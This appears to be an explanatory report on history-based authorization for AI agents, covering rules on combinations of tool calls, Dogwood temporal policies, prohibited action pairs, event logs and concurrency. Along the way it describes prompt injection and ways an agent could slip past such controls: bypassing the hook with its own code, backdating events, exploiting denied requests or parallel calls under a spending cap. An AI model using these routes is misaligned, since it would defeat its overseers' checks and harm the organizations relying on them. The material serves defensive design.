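# History-based authorization for AI agents

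## Why a permission check needs to know what the agent has already done

Under history-based authorization, whether an AI agent may take an action depends on both the action and what has already happened. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through outside tools, such as a customer database, a payment service or an email account. A tool call is a request to one of these tools that names an operation and gives its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. Most permission systems check each tool call in isolation, but a history-based system keeps a record of earlier events, called the history, and consults it before deciding whether to allow the next call.

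A permission check needs the agent's history because actions that are harmless alone can do harm together. An agent that handles complaints has to read customer records and send email. If it reads a record and then emails the contents to a stranger, the company has a data leak, even though the agent used only permissions it needs for its job. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that most of what organizations fear from agents has this form, and that inspecting either step alone reveals nothing wrong. A rule about the combined result of several actions is called an outcome rule.

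Conventional software can leak data in the same way, but a reviewer can read its code beforehand and see whether anything from the database reaches the mailer. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just read, and may take different steps each time it does the same task, so nobody can approve the sequence in advance.

### Who acts, who decides and who enforces

A principal is a person, agent or service in whose name an action happens and whose authority it uses. An action usually has several principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes five layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, the sub-agents that it starts, and the services that carry out the calls. Suppose an employee, Dana, asks an agent to settle a complaint,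 and the agent starts a sub-agent to write to the customer. The email service may receive a valid credential from the sub-agent but no information about Dana. The credential proves which program is calling, but not that Dana's instruction covers this email.

Two components stand between the agent and its tools. The decision point returns an answer for each proposed call: allow, deny or ask a person. The enforcement point is the component that every tool call must pass, and it carries the answer out. (Security engineers write PDP and PEP, for policy decision point and policy enforcement point.)

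Both belong outside the language model. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that models do not reliably tell commands from data, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and a model can't be trusted to check a plan that an attacker has corrupted. A line in the prompt such as "never email customer data" makes a leak less likely, but it can't block the call if the model makes it anyway.

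*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a hook in the software that runs the agent holds each tool call until the authorization service returns a decision, and the call fails if the service is unavailable. The median delay was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements. The protection covers only calls that pass through the hook. An agent that can write and run its own code may find another way to the email server, and Kaptein and colleagues treat the absence of such routes as an unproved assumption about the system's architecture.

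### What a stateless check can and cannot do

A stateless check considers only the current request, so the same request always gets the same answer. Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS uses for its agent product, works this way. AWS rightly presents this as a strength, because an auditor can reproduce any decision and an analysis tool can examine a whole set of rules mathematically before anyone deploys it.

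Many useful rules need no more than this. One of AWS's examples permits refunds below $500 and denies any refund on an order more than 90 days old. Such limits can be very effective when the danger lies in a single call. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to attackers who could talk an agent into unauthorized actions. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The two groups of attackers were comparable but not identical, and Uchibeke's own company built the system. Still, the result is what one would expect, because clever wording can change what the model tries to do but not the payment limit that the check enforces.

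Ordinary access control can't detect when a combination of individually allowed actions breaks a policy, and the notation of Kaptein and colleagues shows why. They write a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is information shared across all the organization's agents. The function returns the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed types and 1 if it isn't.

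Without *P*, the output for an outside email has to be the same whether the agent has just read a customer's file or has done nothing all morning. A rule that allows outside email lets the leak through, while one that denies it prevents the agent from ever writing to a partner or a supplier. Surapani and colleagues describe this dilemma in a worked trace of an attack, where a checkpoint at the email service receives a valid credential and an outside address and must either refuse every such message or let the harmful one pass.

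A check limited to one call also can't enforce a limit on a running total. Under the $500 rule, an agent could make ten payments of $400, and each would pass. The sample credential in Uchibeke's specification lists a daily cap of $25,000 and a limit of $5,000 per transaction, but the decision procedure as published compares the details of one call with fixed limits. To enforce the daily cap, some component has to keep the day's total and supply it with each call, so the check depends on history wherever the total is stored.

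A permission check that considers what the agent has already done can still give predictable answers. Kaptein and colleagues require identical inputs to always produce identical outputs, and they count the agent's path as one of the inputs.

Other safeguards do not solve this problem either. A content filter can find a social security number in an outgoing message, but it cannot detect whether the agent opened a restricted file beforehand. Human approval helps if the reviewer can see what the agent has read. A reviewer who sees only the draft email lacks that information, much like the stateless check.

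### Clocks and logs

Rules about the time of day are much simpler than rules about history, although the two look similar. A ban on refunds outside office hours needs a clock but no record of earlier actions. The 90-day refund rule needs no such record either, because the order date comes with the request. The terms can be confusing because AWS's documentation page *Temporal policies* uses "temporal" for conditions on earlier events in a session (a series of calls grouped under one identifier) and "time-based" for conditions on the clock.

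After-the-fact detection does use history, but too late to prevent anything. A monitoring system that reads the logs can report that an agent opened a customer record at ten o'clock and emailed it to an outsider at three, but by then the outsider has the record. Kaptein and colleagues still see a role for detection, because it may be the only option when an organization uses another company's agent and receives logs but cannot intercept calls. History-based authorization checks the same kind of history before a call runs.

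### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language-model agents. In the 1990s, web browsers began to run mobile code, which is code downloaded from the sites people visited. Browsers sorted these programs by origin and restricted the untrusted ones so tightly that a legitimate text editor from a little-known company could not open a file. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) proposed that browsers also consider what a program had already done. Under one of its rules, a program may open local files for reading or open a network connection, but once it has done one, it may not do the other. This prevents a program from reading local files and sending their contents over the network, regardless of who wrote it.

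Instead of a full log, their system, Deeds, needed only two yes-or-no values for this, recording whether the program had ever opened a file and whether it had ever opened a connection. Keeping the record small mattered because common Java workloads crossed a protection boundary roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. Edjlali and colleagues also saw that the history has to outlast any one program. Otherwise an attacker can break the rule by running several programs in a row, each of which makes only permitted requests. The same problem now arises with sub-agents, and it is a problem of scope, meaning which part of the history counts for a given rule.

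Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, started from a defect in how Java and Microsoft's .NET assigned rights to code. Those systems looked at the stack, the list of procedures still in progress. If procedure A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C, B is no longer on the stack when C runs, although B may have left behind a bad value on which C will act. Abadi and Fournet made rights depend on all the code that had run. Whenever a piece of code executes, the current rights shrink to those that they share with that code's own rights:

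new current rights = old current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

After untrusted code without the right to delete files has run and finished, trusted code can't delete files either, unless it explicitly restores its rights.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann accepted that the history-based approach is safe but objected that it may stop authorized code from running. For agents, denying a legitimate action is a false block, and a history rule can easily cause one. For example, the rule may treat an email as suspicious because of an earlier read, even though the email has nothing to do with what the agent read.

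### How open the problem is in 2026

Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. One is runtime enforcement, and the other is aggregation bounds, their term for limits on what an agent can put together from accesses that are each permitted. They rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Eight families got no credit for aggregation bounds, and the other two, which track where data flows and where it came from, were rated "partial". They also examined three ways of building an agent system, including one on Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and found that none covered this requirement.

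In that finding, aggregation includes inference, as when an assistant combines a calendar, a location and some emails and works out a relationship that none of them disclosed. A record of tool calls will not catch much of that. Reading a sensitive file and then sending an email is easier to catch, and for such cases the review, under runtime enforcement, calls for checks that take the earlier steps into account. The ratings are also two authors' judgements about a selected literature, much of it preprints, and don't cover systems outside it.

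Mechanisms exist for the easier case. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several, including Bounded Agents, which keeps a session's history and budgets so that it can reject prohibited combinations, and VIGIL, which checks the order of tool calls and the values passed between them. AWS now also offers history-aware rules in a language called Dogwood. These examples do not resolve the harder part of the review's complaint. The review found no mechanism that ties a cumulative limit on information to the user's original task, and a record of past calls does not by itself show which calls belong together.

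### Six steps on behalf of Dana

A small example shows where the difficulty lies. A company gives its agents two outcome rules:

- **Rule N:** no email to anyone outside the company after a read of a customer record.
- **Rule B:** refunds may not total more than $5,000.

Agents take or attempt six actions for Dana over two days. A task (T1, T2, T3) is one piece of work with a start and an end. An originating request (Q1, Q2) is the instruction that starts a chain of tasks, sub-agents and calls. A sub-agent that Q1 started performs T2.

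| Step | Time | Task | Originating request | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:00 | T1 | Q1 | Read a customer record |
| 2 | Monday 10:05 | T1 | Q1 | Refund $2,000 |
| 3 | Monday 15:00 | T2 | Q1 | Try to email that record to an outsider |
| 4 | Monday 15:10 | T2 | Q1 | Refund $2,000 |
| 5 | Tuesday 09:00 | T3 | Q2 | Email a partner about an unrelated matter |
| 6 | Tuesday 09:05 | T3 | Q2 | Refund $2,000 |

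Step 3 is harmful because it would give a customer's data to a stranger. Step 5 is legitimate. A stateless check that lets Dana's agents read records, send outside email and refund up to $5,000 at a time would allow all six steps.

Rule N does better only if its scope suits the case. In both steps 3 and 5, the agent sends an outside email for Dana after reading a customer record in an earlier task. Step 3 comes five hours after the read and stems from the same request, while step 5 comes 23 hours after it and stems from a new one. Similarly, the refunds total $6,000, of which $4,000 falls under Q1, and whether that is too much depends on whether the company meant its cap to apply per complaint, per day or per employee. As worded, neither rule specifies which earlier events count.

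## How rules about combinations of actions are written

A program can only apply rule N or rule B once someone has written it in an exact form. In that form, a rule is a function with two inputs, the proposed action and the part of the history within the rule's scope, and it returns one of three answers:

*r*(*a*, *h*) ∈ {allow, deny, ask}

*a* is the proposed tool call with its arguments, and *h* is the list of earlier events that the rule takes into account. Rule N returns "deny" if *a* is an email to an outsider and *h* contains a read of a customer record.

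Several rules may apply to one call, so the system also needs a way to combine their results. AWS allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does, so an agent can't use a tool that no rule covers.

AWS's rules return only allow or deny, while the rule language in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) has "ask" built in. Each rule in that language names a triggering event, conditions and a response. The response may be to require the user's confirmation or to have a language model re-examine what the agent is doing, although prompt injection may mislead that model too. In a language without "ask", the usual substitute is a gate, a rule that denies the call until an approval appears in the history.

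The "policies on paths" of Kaptein and colleagues are more general than *r*. Their function π also takes the agent and shared information as inputs, and it returns a probability. *r* corresponds to the case where that probability is always 0 or 1. A probability is useful for questions that no exact condition can settle, such as whether an email paraphrases a customer's file. But someone has to choose cut-offs, for example to deny above 0.8 and ask a person between 0.2 and 0.8, and the number of false blocks depends on that choice.

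### Eight forms

Most of the rules that people want for agents take one of a few forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden pair | No email to an outsider after a read of a customer record |
| Forbidden ordered series | No publishing of a file after a read of a customer record and then a write to a file |
| Prerequisite | A transfer may go only to an account that the agent has looked up |
| Single-use approval | Each approval covers one refund |
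| Count limit | No more than three transfers in five minutes |
| Running total | Refunds may not total more than $5,000 |
| Mutual exclusion | An agent may add a supplier or approve a payment, but not both |
| Allowed sequence | Look up the balance, then the transaction history, then make the transfer |

Prerequisites, single-use approvals and allowed sequences are gates, which allow an action only if something it needs is already in the history. The other forms are forbid rules, under which something in the history removes a permission the agent would otherwise have.

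In this report, a forbidden pair blocks two actions in only one order. Rule N blocks an email after a read, but an agent may still open a customer record after emailing a partner. Mutual exclusion blocks both orders, as the file-or-network rule in Deeds does. AWS's guide *Authoring temporal policies* implements mutual exclusion with two `forbid` rules, because each rule blocks only one order.

Prerequisites are much stronger when the rule compares values as well as types of action. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only if an earlier balance lookup returned the account number used in the transfer. This stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. If the rule required only that some lookup had happened, looking up one account would let the agent transfer money to any account.

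Rules can also depend on past denials. Another AWS example forbids transfers for three minutes after the system denies a balance lookup. Such a rule slows an attacker who probes the system by steering an agent and watching which calls fail.

A strict sequence of actions needs a state machine, which stores the agent's current position in the sequence and lists the actions it may take from there. AWS instead builds the allowed sequence in the table from two prerequisites: the history check requires a completed balance lookup in the last five minutes, and the transfer requires a completed history check in the last five minutes. A transfer can therefore happen almost ten minutes after the balance lookup. The agent can also make several transfers after one history check, because a transfer doesn't invalidate the check.

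Writing a list of permitted sequences by hand is difficult because agents decide for themselves how to carry out a task. The research system AgentGuardian instead learns permitted sequences from recorded runs of the agent. If the recordings don't include an unusual but legitimate sequence, the system will wrongly block it. The system may also learn to allow a harmful action that appears in a recorded run.

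### "Formerly", "since", count and sum

Four operators can express most of these forms. Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be the events in *h*, with times *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ. Let *T* be the present time and *w* the window's length. Let φ and ψ be descriptions that an event may or may not match, such as "a completed refund on order 17".

"Formerly within *w*, φ" is true if at least one matching event happened in the window:

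∃*i*: φ(*e*ᵢ) and *T* − *t*ᵢ ≤ *w*

"φ since within *w* ψ" is true if an event matching ψ happened in the window and every later event matches φ:

∃*i*: ψ(*e*ᵢ) and *T* − *t*ᵢ ≤ *w*, and φ(*e*ₖ) for every *k* > *i*

"Formerly" isn't enough to enforce single-use approval. Let ψ be "an approval" and φ be "anything except a completed refund", with a window of one hour. A manager approves a refund at 10:00, and the agent makes it at 10:02. If the agent tries a second refund at 10:03, "formerly within one hour, an approval" is still true and remains so until 11:00, but the "since" condition is false because a completed refund has followed the approval. A new approval at 10:05 makes the "since" condition true again because no refund has followed that approval.

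The other two operators produce numbers, which a rule then compares with a limit:

count = the number of *i* with φ(*e*ᵢ) and *T* − *t*ᵢ ≤ *w*

sum = the total of *x*(*e*ᵢ) over the same events, where *x* is a field such as the amount

These operators come from metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means formulas can refer to the order of events, and "metric" means they can refer to lengths of time. "First-order" means variables can stand for values, so a formula can require an earlier event and the current one to share an account number.

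Rules about structured data are hard to write in this logic. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider point out in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* that temporal logics, though widely used to check running systems, require awkward encodings to express properties of even basic structures such as lists. They extend the logic with a small programming language to avoid this. The limitation matters for agents because the arguments of tool calls are often lists or nested records. For example, an email may have twenty recipients, and a rule about outside recipients has to check each one.

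### Rules N and B in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026, according to the AWS Open Source Blog. The language extends Cedar with a `when temporal` block for conditions on earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that the interpreter first evaluates the temporal condition against the recorded events and stores the result in a field of the request. Cedar then makes its usual stateless decision, with that field as one more input.

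Rule N could look like this, with invented names for the tools:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CrmTarget___read_customer"::request{
        eventResource: resource
    }
}
unless { context.input.to like "*@example.com" };
```

The first part selects the action to control, which here is sending email. The temporal block checks for a read of a customer record in the last 24 hours. The `unless` line exempts mail to colleagues. This exemption is safe only if the tool accepts a single address, because a string that starts with a stranger's address and ends with a colleague's would also match the pattern. With `::request`, the rule counts reads that the agent has requested even if they haven't finished, which matters when calls overlap.

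AWS requires every temporal condition to include the line `eventResource: resource`, which restricts the match to events on the same resource as the current request. In AWS's examples, that resource is the gateway that the calls go through. If the customer database and the email service are behind different gateways, this version of rule N would presumably miss the read.

Rule B needs a sum:

```
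forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTarget___refund",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (refunded: Long).
        (sum r for (r: Long), (i: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (AgentCore::Action::"PayTarget___refund"::request{
                eventResource: resource, input.amount: r } && tp(i)))) == refunded
        && refunded > 5000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of all refunds requested in the window, including the current one, and applies if the total exceeds $5,000. The expression `tp(i)` distinguishes refunds by their position in the history. Sums in this kind of logic count identical matches only once, so without `tp(i)` two refunds of $2,000 would count as one.

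The open-source language has shorthand for common cases like this, including `sum_within`, `count_within` and `count_distinct_within`. The last counts distinct values, which would help enforce a rule that two people must approve a payment. A plain count can't enforce that rule. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not distinct principals, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy a threshold of two. AWS's documentation for its own agent service lists only `count` and `sum`.

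An approval gate is a `permit` rule. This one lets the agent make a refund only after an approval for the same order and amount, and each approval works once:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTarget___refund",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"PayTarget___refund"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.orderId: context.input.orderId
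    }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"DeskTarget___approve_refund"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The gate has two weak points that aren't visible in the code. If anyone adds a broader `permit` rule for refunds, the agent no longer needs the approval, because one applicable `permit` is enough. The approval is also the result of a tool call, which the agent itself may well make. For the gate to protect the company, the approval tool must return `true` only after a person has agreed.

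Neither rule N nor rule B can be translated exactly. AWS limits the window of a temporal condition to 24 hours and the history to one session, so rule B becomes a cap for each session and day. If the six steps taken for Dana all carry the same session identifier, and we ignore the approval gate, rule N denies the leak at step 3 but also the harmless email at step 5, which comes 23 hours after the read. Rule B denies the refund at step 6, which would bring the total to $6,000. Different session identifiers would give different results.

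Rule writers also lose some certainty with temporal conditions because, as InfoQ reports, these conditions don't work with the automated reasoning tools that can analyse a set of Cedar rules. AWS gives this as its reason for making a separate language. Evaluation can also take longer as the event log grows.

AWS has since previewed Greenlight, a service that helps teams write rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and tool-call logs, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. It is unclear whether that reasoning covers temporal conditions, given the limitation at Dogwood's release. Greenlight also shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. The same kind of test could work for history rules if the logs preserve the order of calls.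 AWS's log-only mode allows a similar test on live traffic, because it records the decision a temporal rule would have produced without enforcing it.

### Prohibited pairs in the Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Its model, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), sorts tool calls into a small number of action types, such as "read", "write" and "send outside". It then stores a set *X* of pairs of types that may not both occur in one session. Each pair is a two-element subset of *A*, the set of all permitted types.

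To enforce *X*, the system keeps a set of the call types the agent has already used. When the agent proposes a call of type *u*, the system checks whether {*u*, *v*} is a prohibited pair for any type *v* in that set. The work per check grows with the number of distinct types used, not the total number of calls.

*X* is one part of a bundle of permissions (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* lists the permitted resources and *D* the permitted classes of data. When one agent delegates work to another, the system combines the delegating agent's bundle with the bundle for the new agent's role:

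(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The combined bundle keeps only the permissions that both bundles share, as in Abadi and Fournet's formula for running code, but it keeps every prohibition from either one. A sub-agent therefore remains subject to any prohibited pair of actions that applied to the agent that started it.

Muruaga proves a theorem called Composition Soundness. Suppose that every prohibited outcome, such as a data leak, requires two particular types of action, and that *X* contains such a pair for every prohibited outcome. Then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. The proof is by contradiction. If an allowed sequence did produce one, both types in some pair in *X* must have occurred. One occurred first, so it was already in the set of used types when the agent proposed the other, and the check would have denied that call.

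The argument holds only if *X* is complete, the system decides on calls one at a time, and *X* doesn't change during a session. If two sub-agents propose a read and an email at the same moment and the system checks both before recording either, both can pass.

Completeness is the hardest to guarantee. Under the theorem, protection depends entirely on the list of pairs, and no proof can show whether someone forgot a way to leak data. When Muruaga removed one pair in a test, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. His test domains needed only three to nine pairs each, and he argues that the number grows with the outcomes an organization wants to prevent, not with the number of tools.

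APC's pairs are stricter than rule N because they are mutual exclusions. Under the pair {read customer data, send outside}, an agent that emails a partner can't open a customer record for the rest of the session, even though the email couldn't have contained anything from that record.

When a task needs both actions in a pair, whoever starts the session may declare an intent that authorizes both types, and the system then removes that pair from *X* for the session. The theorem still applies to the shorter list, but it gives no protection against an outcome that only the removed pair covered. An agent that sends customers their own records is an obvious candidate for this exemption, but an attacker would also like to control such an agent.

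Some attacks need more than two types of action, and the company can't practically ban any pair of them. APC therefore also supports bans on ordered series of actions. The system denies a call that would complete the series in order, even if there were other calls in between. Muruaga's example is an agent that reads confidential data, writes it to an intermediate place and then sends it out. A two-action series would express rule N exactly, since it blocks an email after a read but not a read after an email. However, a series doesn't allow exemptions through the declared intent, as a pair does.

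A series of action types doesn't show whether the same data moved through all the steps. An agent may read a customer record, write an unrelated report and then send someone a price list, and these actions would still match the prohibited series. Dogwood can narrow some rules by comparing values such as order numbers, but pairs and series of types contain no values to compare. Kaptein and colleagues' function could in principle make this distinction because it receives the full path of steps, but someone would have to write a function that does so.

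### Naming effects instead of tools

The Dogwood version of rule N has a serious gap. It controls only the `send_email` tool, but an agent can also send text to outsiders through a calendar invitation, a comment on a shared document or a post on a public web page. An agent that has read a customer record could paste it into a meeting description and invite an outsider, and the rule would not apply.

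A better rule names an effect class, which is a label shared by all tools whose calls have the same effect. Rule N then forbids any call that "sends data outside" after any call that "reads customer data". When the company adds a messaging tool, someone labels the tool and the rule covers it unchanged.

Effect classes also keep the number of rules manageable. One of Muruaga's test domains, an office workspace, has 32 tools in eight classes, so there are 496 possible pairs of tools but only 28 pairs of classes. Seven prohibited pairs and eight series were enough for that domain.

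A correct rule can fail if a tool is labelled wrongly. In one benchmark, APC failed to block two data-export tools because the classifier had labelled them "write". The list already contained the relevant pair, reading and sending outside, and Muruaga notes that APC would have blocked both tools if they had been labelled correctly.

Labels for whole tools are often too coarse, because the effect of a call depends on its arguments. The same email tool can send a message to a colleague or to someone outside the company. One call can also have several effects. For example, a calendar invitation changes a calendar and sends data outside. The labelling step therefore has to look at each call and may need to attach more than one label. Classes that are too broad can also make rules block harmless actions. If reading a product manual and reading a customer record both count as "read", rule N will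 stop an agent from emailing a supplier after it reads the manual.

Dogwood takes its list of actions from the description an agent's tools provide, with one action per tool, so a rule that covers an effect class has to list every tool in it. If each tool needs its own `formerly` condition, as in AWS's examples, a rule about five tools that read customer data would exceed the limit of three temporal operators per policy. The policy writer can split that rule into two `forbid` rules without changing its effect. Splitting doesn't work for a running total, because an agent with two refund tools and a separate $5,000 cap on each could pay out $10,000.

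### What blocking can and cannot enforce

Fred B. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only stop the next step. One of his examples, that a program may not send messages after reading a file, is almost the same as rule N. A two-state machine enforces it. It starts in a state that allows sending, moves to the other state when the program reads a file, and stops the program if it then tries to send.

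Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that nothing bad ever happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it, so the monitor has to stop the program just before that step. All eight forms in the table are safety properties. For example, a refund without an approval breaks its rule at the moment the refund happens. A decision point for agents has the same limit, although it denies one call and lets the agent continue instead of stopping it.

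Some important policies, such as "Outsiders must learn nothing about customers from the agent's emails", aren't safety properties. Whether an email reveals something depends on whether the agent would have written a different email if the customer record had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that actually happened. Rule N is a stricter substitute that a monitor can enforce. It blocks every outside email after a read, including emails that the record didn't influence.

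A monitor that can only deny calls can't enforce liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen. Suppose that the agent must record every refund in the accounts. The monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken this rule, because the agent may still record a missing refund later. With a one-hour deadline, the monitor could detect a violation, but denying calls wouldn't make the agent record the refund. A more powerful component could record the refund itself, but it would need write access to the accounts and enough information to make the entry correctly. Dogwood did not support liveness properties at its release, although InfoQ lists them among AWS's plans.

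Often the practical solution is to turn the obligation to record each refund into a condition for making the next one. A monitor can enforce this by blocking any new refund until the agent has recorded the last one. The condition is still weaker than the original requirement, because an agent that makes one refund and then stops never has to record it.

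## How the record is kept and a request decided

Rules N and B work only if some component records what agents do and looks up the relevant events before each new call. In AWS's agent product, this component is the gateway, through which an agent reaches its tools.

### One refund from start to finish

In Dana's example, a sub-agent asks for a $2,000 refund at 15:10 on Monday. Suppose rule B covers everything that agents do under the originating request Q1. The decision then goes as follows:

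1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment service.
2. It fixes the arguments by copying the order number and the amount. Only this copy may go on to the payment service.
3. It identifies the principal and the scope. A credential shows that the sub-agent acts for Dana, and an identifier shows that the call belongs to Q1.
4. The decision point fetches the history in that scope, which includes the $2,000 refund from 10:05.
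5. It evaluates the rules. The refunds would total $4,000, which is under the cap, so the answer is "allow".
6. The system records the request, or reserves $2,000 of the cap, before any money moves.
7. The enforcement point passes the call to the payment service, which makes the refund.
8. The system records the result, including any values that the service returned.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar sequence, but it mentions adding an action to the history only after the action succeeds. According to AWS's documentation, the gateway also records the request itself. A spending cap needs that earlier record when an agent makes several calls at once.

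An amount is easy to keep fixed after the check, but an argument that points to something else is harder. If an email's attachment is a link to a shared file, someone can change the file after the check, so the enforcement point has to copy the file or tie the decision to one version of it.

Identifying the principal is difficult when a call passes through several programs. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a signed token that carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity. Each time the work moves from the gateway to an agent and back, AWS's software exchanges the token for a new one that keeps both values. The gateway can therefore add a sub-agent's call to the same history as the call that started it.

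### What an event has to contain

In AWS's product, an event records the action and its kind, the arguments, the principal, the resource, a request identifier and the session identifier. If the tool succeeds, a second event also records the values it returned. The request identifier links a result to the call that produced it, which matters when an agent makes two identical refunds. The system also needs the time of each event, because most history rules apply to a time window. AWS's fields don't include the originating request or an effect class, so a system with rules about either has to add that field.

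The agent can't supply this record. Its account of what it has done comes from a language model and may leave out a read or include an approval that never happened, and an attacker who has planted instructions can make either error more likely. A prerequisite that stops transfers to made-up account numbers therefore has to check the transfer against the number the lookup tool returned, not the one the agent reports.

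A record outside the agent can still be wrong. According to InfoQ, AWS expects anyone who runs Dogwood themselves to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and consistent names for actions and fields, among other things. An agent that could set its own timestamps could backdate a read so that it fell outside rule N's window. If a developer renames the refund tool, earlier refunds may no longer match rule B. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production, so anyone who uses it in production has to build the event log around it.

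### Requests, responses and errors

The AWS documentation distinguishes three kinds of event:

| Event | When the gateway records it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | For each authorized request | The arguments |
| Response | When the tool returns successfully | The arguments and the returned values |
| Error | When a policy denies the call or the tool returns an error | The arguments |

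Rule writers have to choose whether a rule matches requests or responses. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* notes that caps are usually about attempts and prerequisites about outcomes. In its example of a prerequisite, a bank lets an agent transfer money only after the agent has verified the caller's identity. The rule has to match a response in which the verification succeeded, because a rule that matched the request would also allow the transfer after a failed verification.

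A rule that refers to its own action also includes the current request when it checks the record. This is useful for a limit of three calls, because the fourth call brings the count to four and the rule denies it. But it can break a cool-down, which forbids a transfer within one minute of the last one. If the cool-down matches requests, each transfer's own request triggers it, so the agent can never transfer anything. Matching responses solves this, because the current call doesn't have a response yet.

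AWS's pages are inconsistent about whether a denied call counts as a request. According to the documentation, the gateway records a request event for each authorized request, but according to the post on natural-language authoring, denied and failed attempts count too. Suppose an agent has refunded $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. It then requests a $4,000 refund, which the cap denies, and another for $2,000. If the denied attempt counts, the total is $8,000 and the cap denies the last refund too. Otherwise, the total is $4,000 and the refund goes through. Counting denied attempts would also let one mistyped request for $50,000 block every later refund until it left the window.

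Subtracting the amounts in error events to correct for this could be dangerous. If a denied call appears as an error but not as a request, a denied request for $10,000 would lower the running total by $10,000. An agent could then make room under the cap by requesting refunds it knows the system will deny. Anyone who relies on a cap should test how the service treats denials before going live.

### Three transfers at once

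Agents often make several calls in parallel. InfoQ reports an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers before any settles. The result depends on which events count toward the cap.

| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
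| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

A cap on responses lets the agent transfer $6,000, because no transfer has finished when the system decides on each one. Adding the current $2,000 transfer to the total wouldn't help, since the total would still be under the cap. A cap on requests denies the third transfer.

Counting requests works only if the system records each request before deciding the next. Even with a correct rule, if three servers each read the history before any of them has written to it, each will find a total of $2,000 and allow its transfer.

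Single-use approval has the same weakness and is harder to repair. The gate in the previous section allows a refund if no refund has completed since the approval. Two refunds sent together would both pass on one approval, because neither has completed. If the gate checked for refund requests instead of completed refunds, it would deny every refund, because the current request would itself come after the approval. A safer gate allows a refund only if the number of refund requests for the order, including the current one, does not exceed the number of approvals.

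### Checking and recording in one operation

The general solution is atomic admission, which means that the system checks the history and records the new request in one operation that no other call can interrupt. For a spending cap, let *L* be the limit, *C* the total of completed payments, *R* the total reserved for payments in progress, and *x* the new amount. The system allows the payment only if

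*C* + *R* + *x* ≤ *L*

and in the same operation it adds *x* to *R*. If the payment succeeds, *x* moves from *R* to *C*. If it fails, the system subtracts *x* from *R*. In the three-transfer example, *R* rises to $2,000 and then to $4,000, and the system denies the third transfer. If the first transfer then fails, *R* falls back to $2,000 and the agent can try the third again. A plain sum of requests would still count the failed transfer.

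Engineers can achieve this in a few ways, with different trade-offs. The simplest is to decide one request at a time for each scope. This works for any rule that counts requests, but it creates a queue. If a decision takes 50 milliseconds, a scope can handle at most 20 calls per second. That is plenty for an agent working on one complaint, but far too slow for 100 agents that share a history and each make one call per second. The system could also make the next request wait until the tool has returned and the result is in the history, which would make rules about responses safe too. But then a tool that takes five seconds would limit the whole scope to 12 calls per minute.

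Another option is a conditional update, in which the database changes the total from $2,000 to $4,000 only if it is still $2,000. If another call has changed it, the system reads the new total and decides again. Calls that touch different totals can go ahead in parallel. Conditional updates suit rules that depend on a few stored values. For a rule that searches the whole log, any new event may matter, so the system would often have to repeat decisions in a busy scope.

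With reservations, the system also has to find out what happened to each call. If the payment service doesn't respond, the money may or may not have moved. The system should keep the reservation until the outcome is confirmed, because releasing it early could let the agent exceed the cap. But keeping it forever would block legitimate payments.

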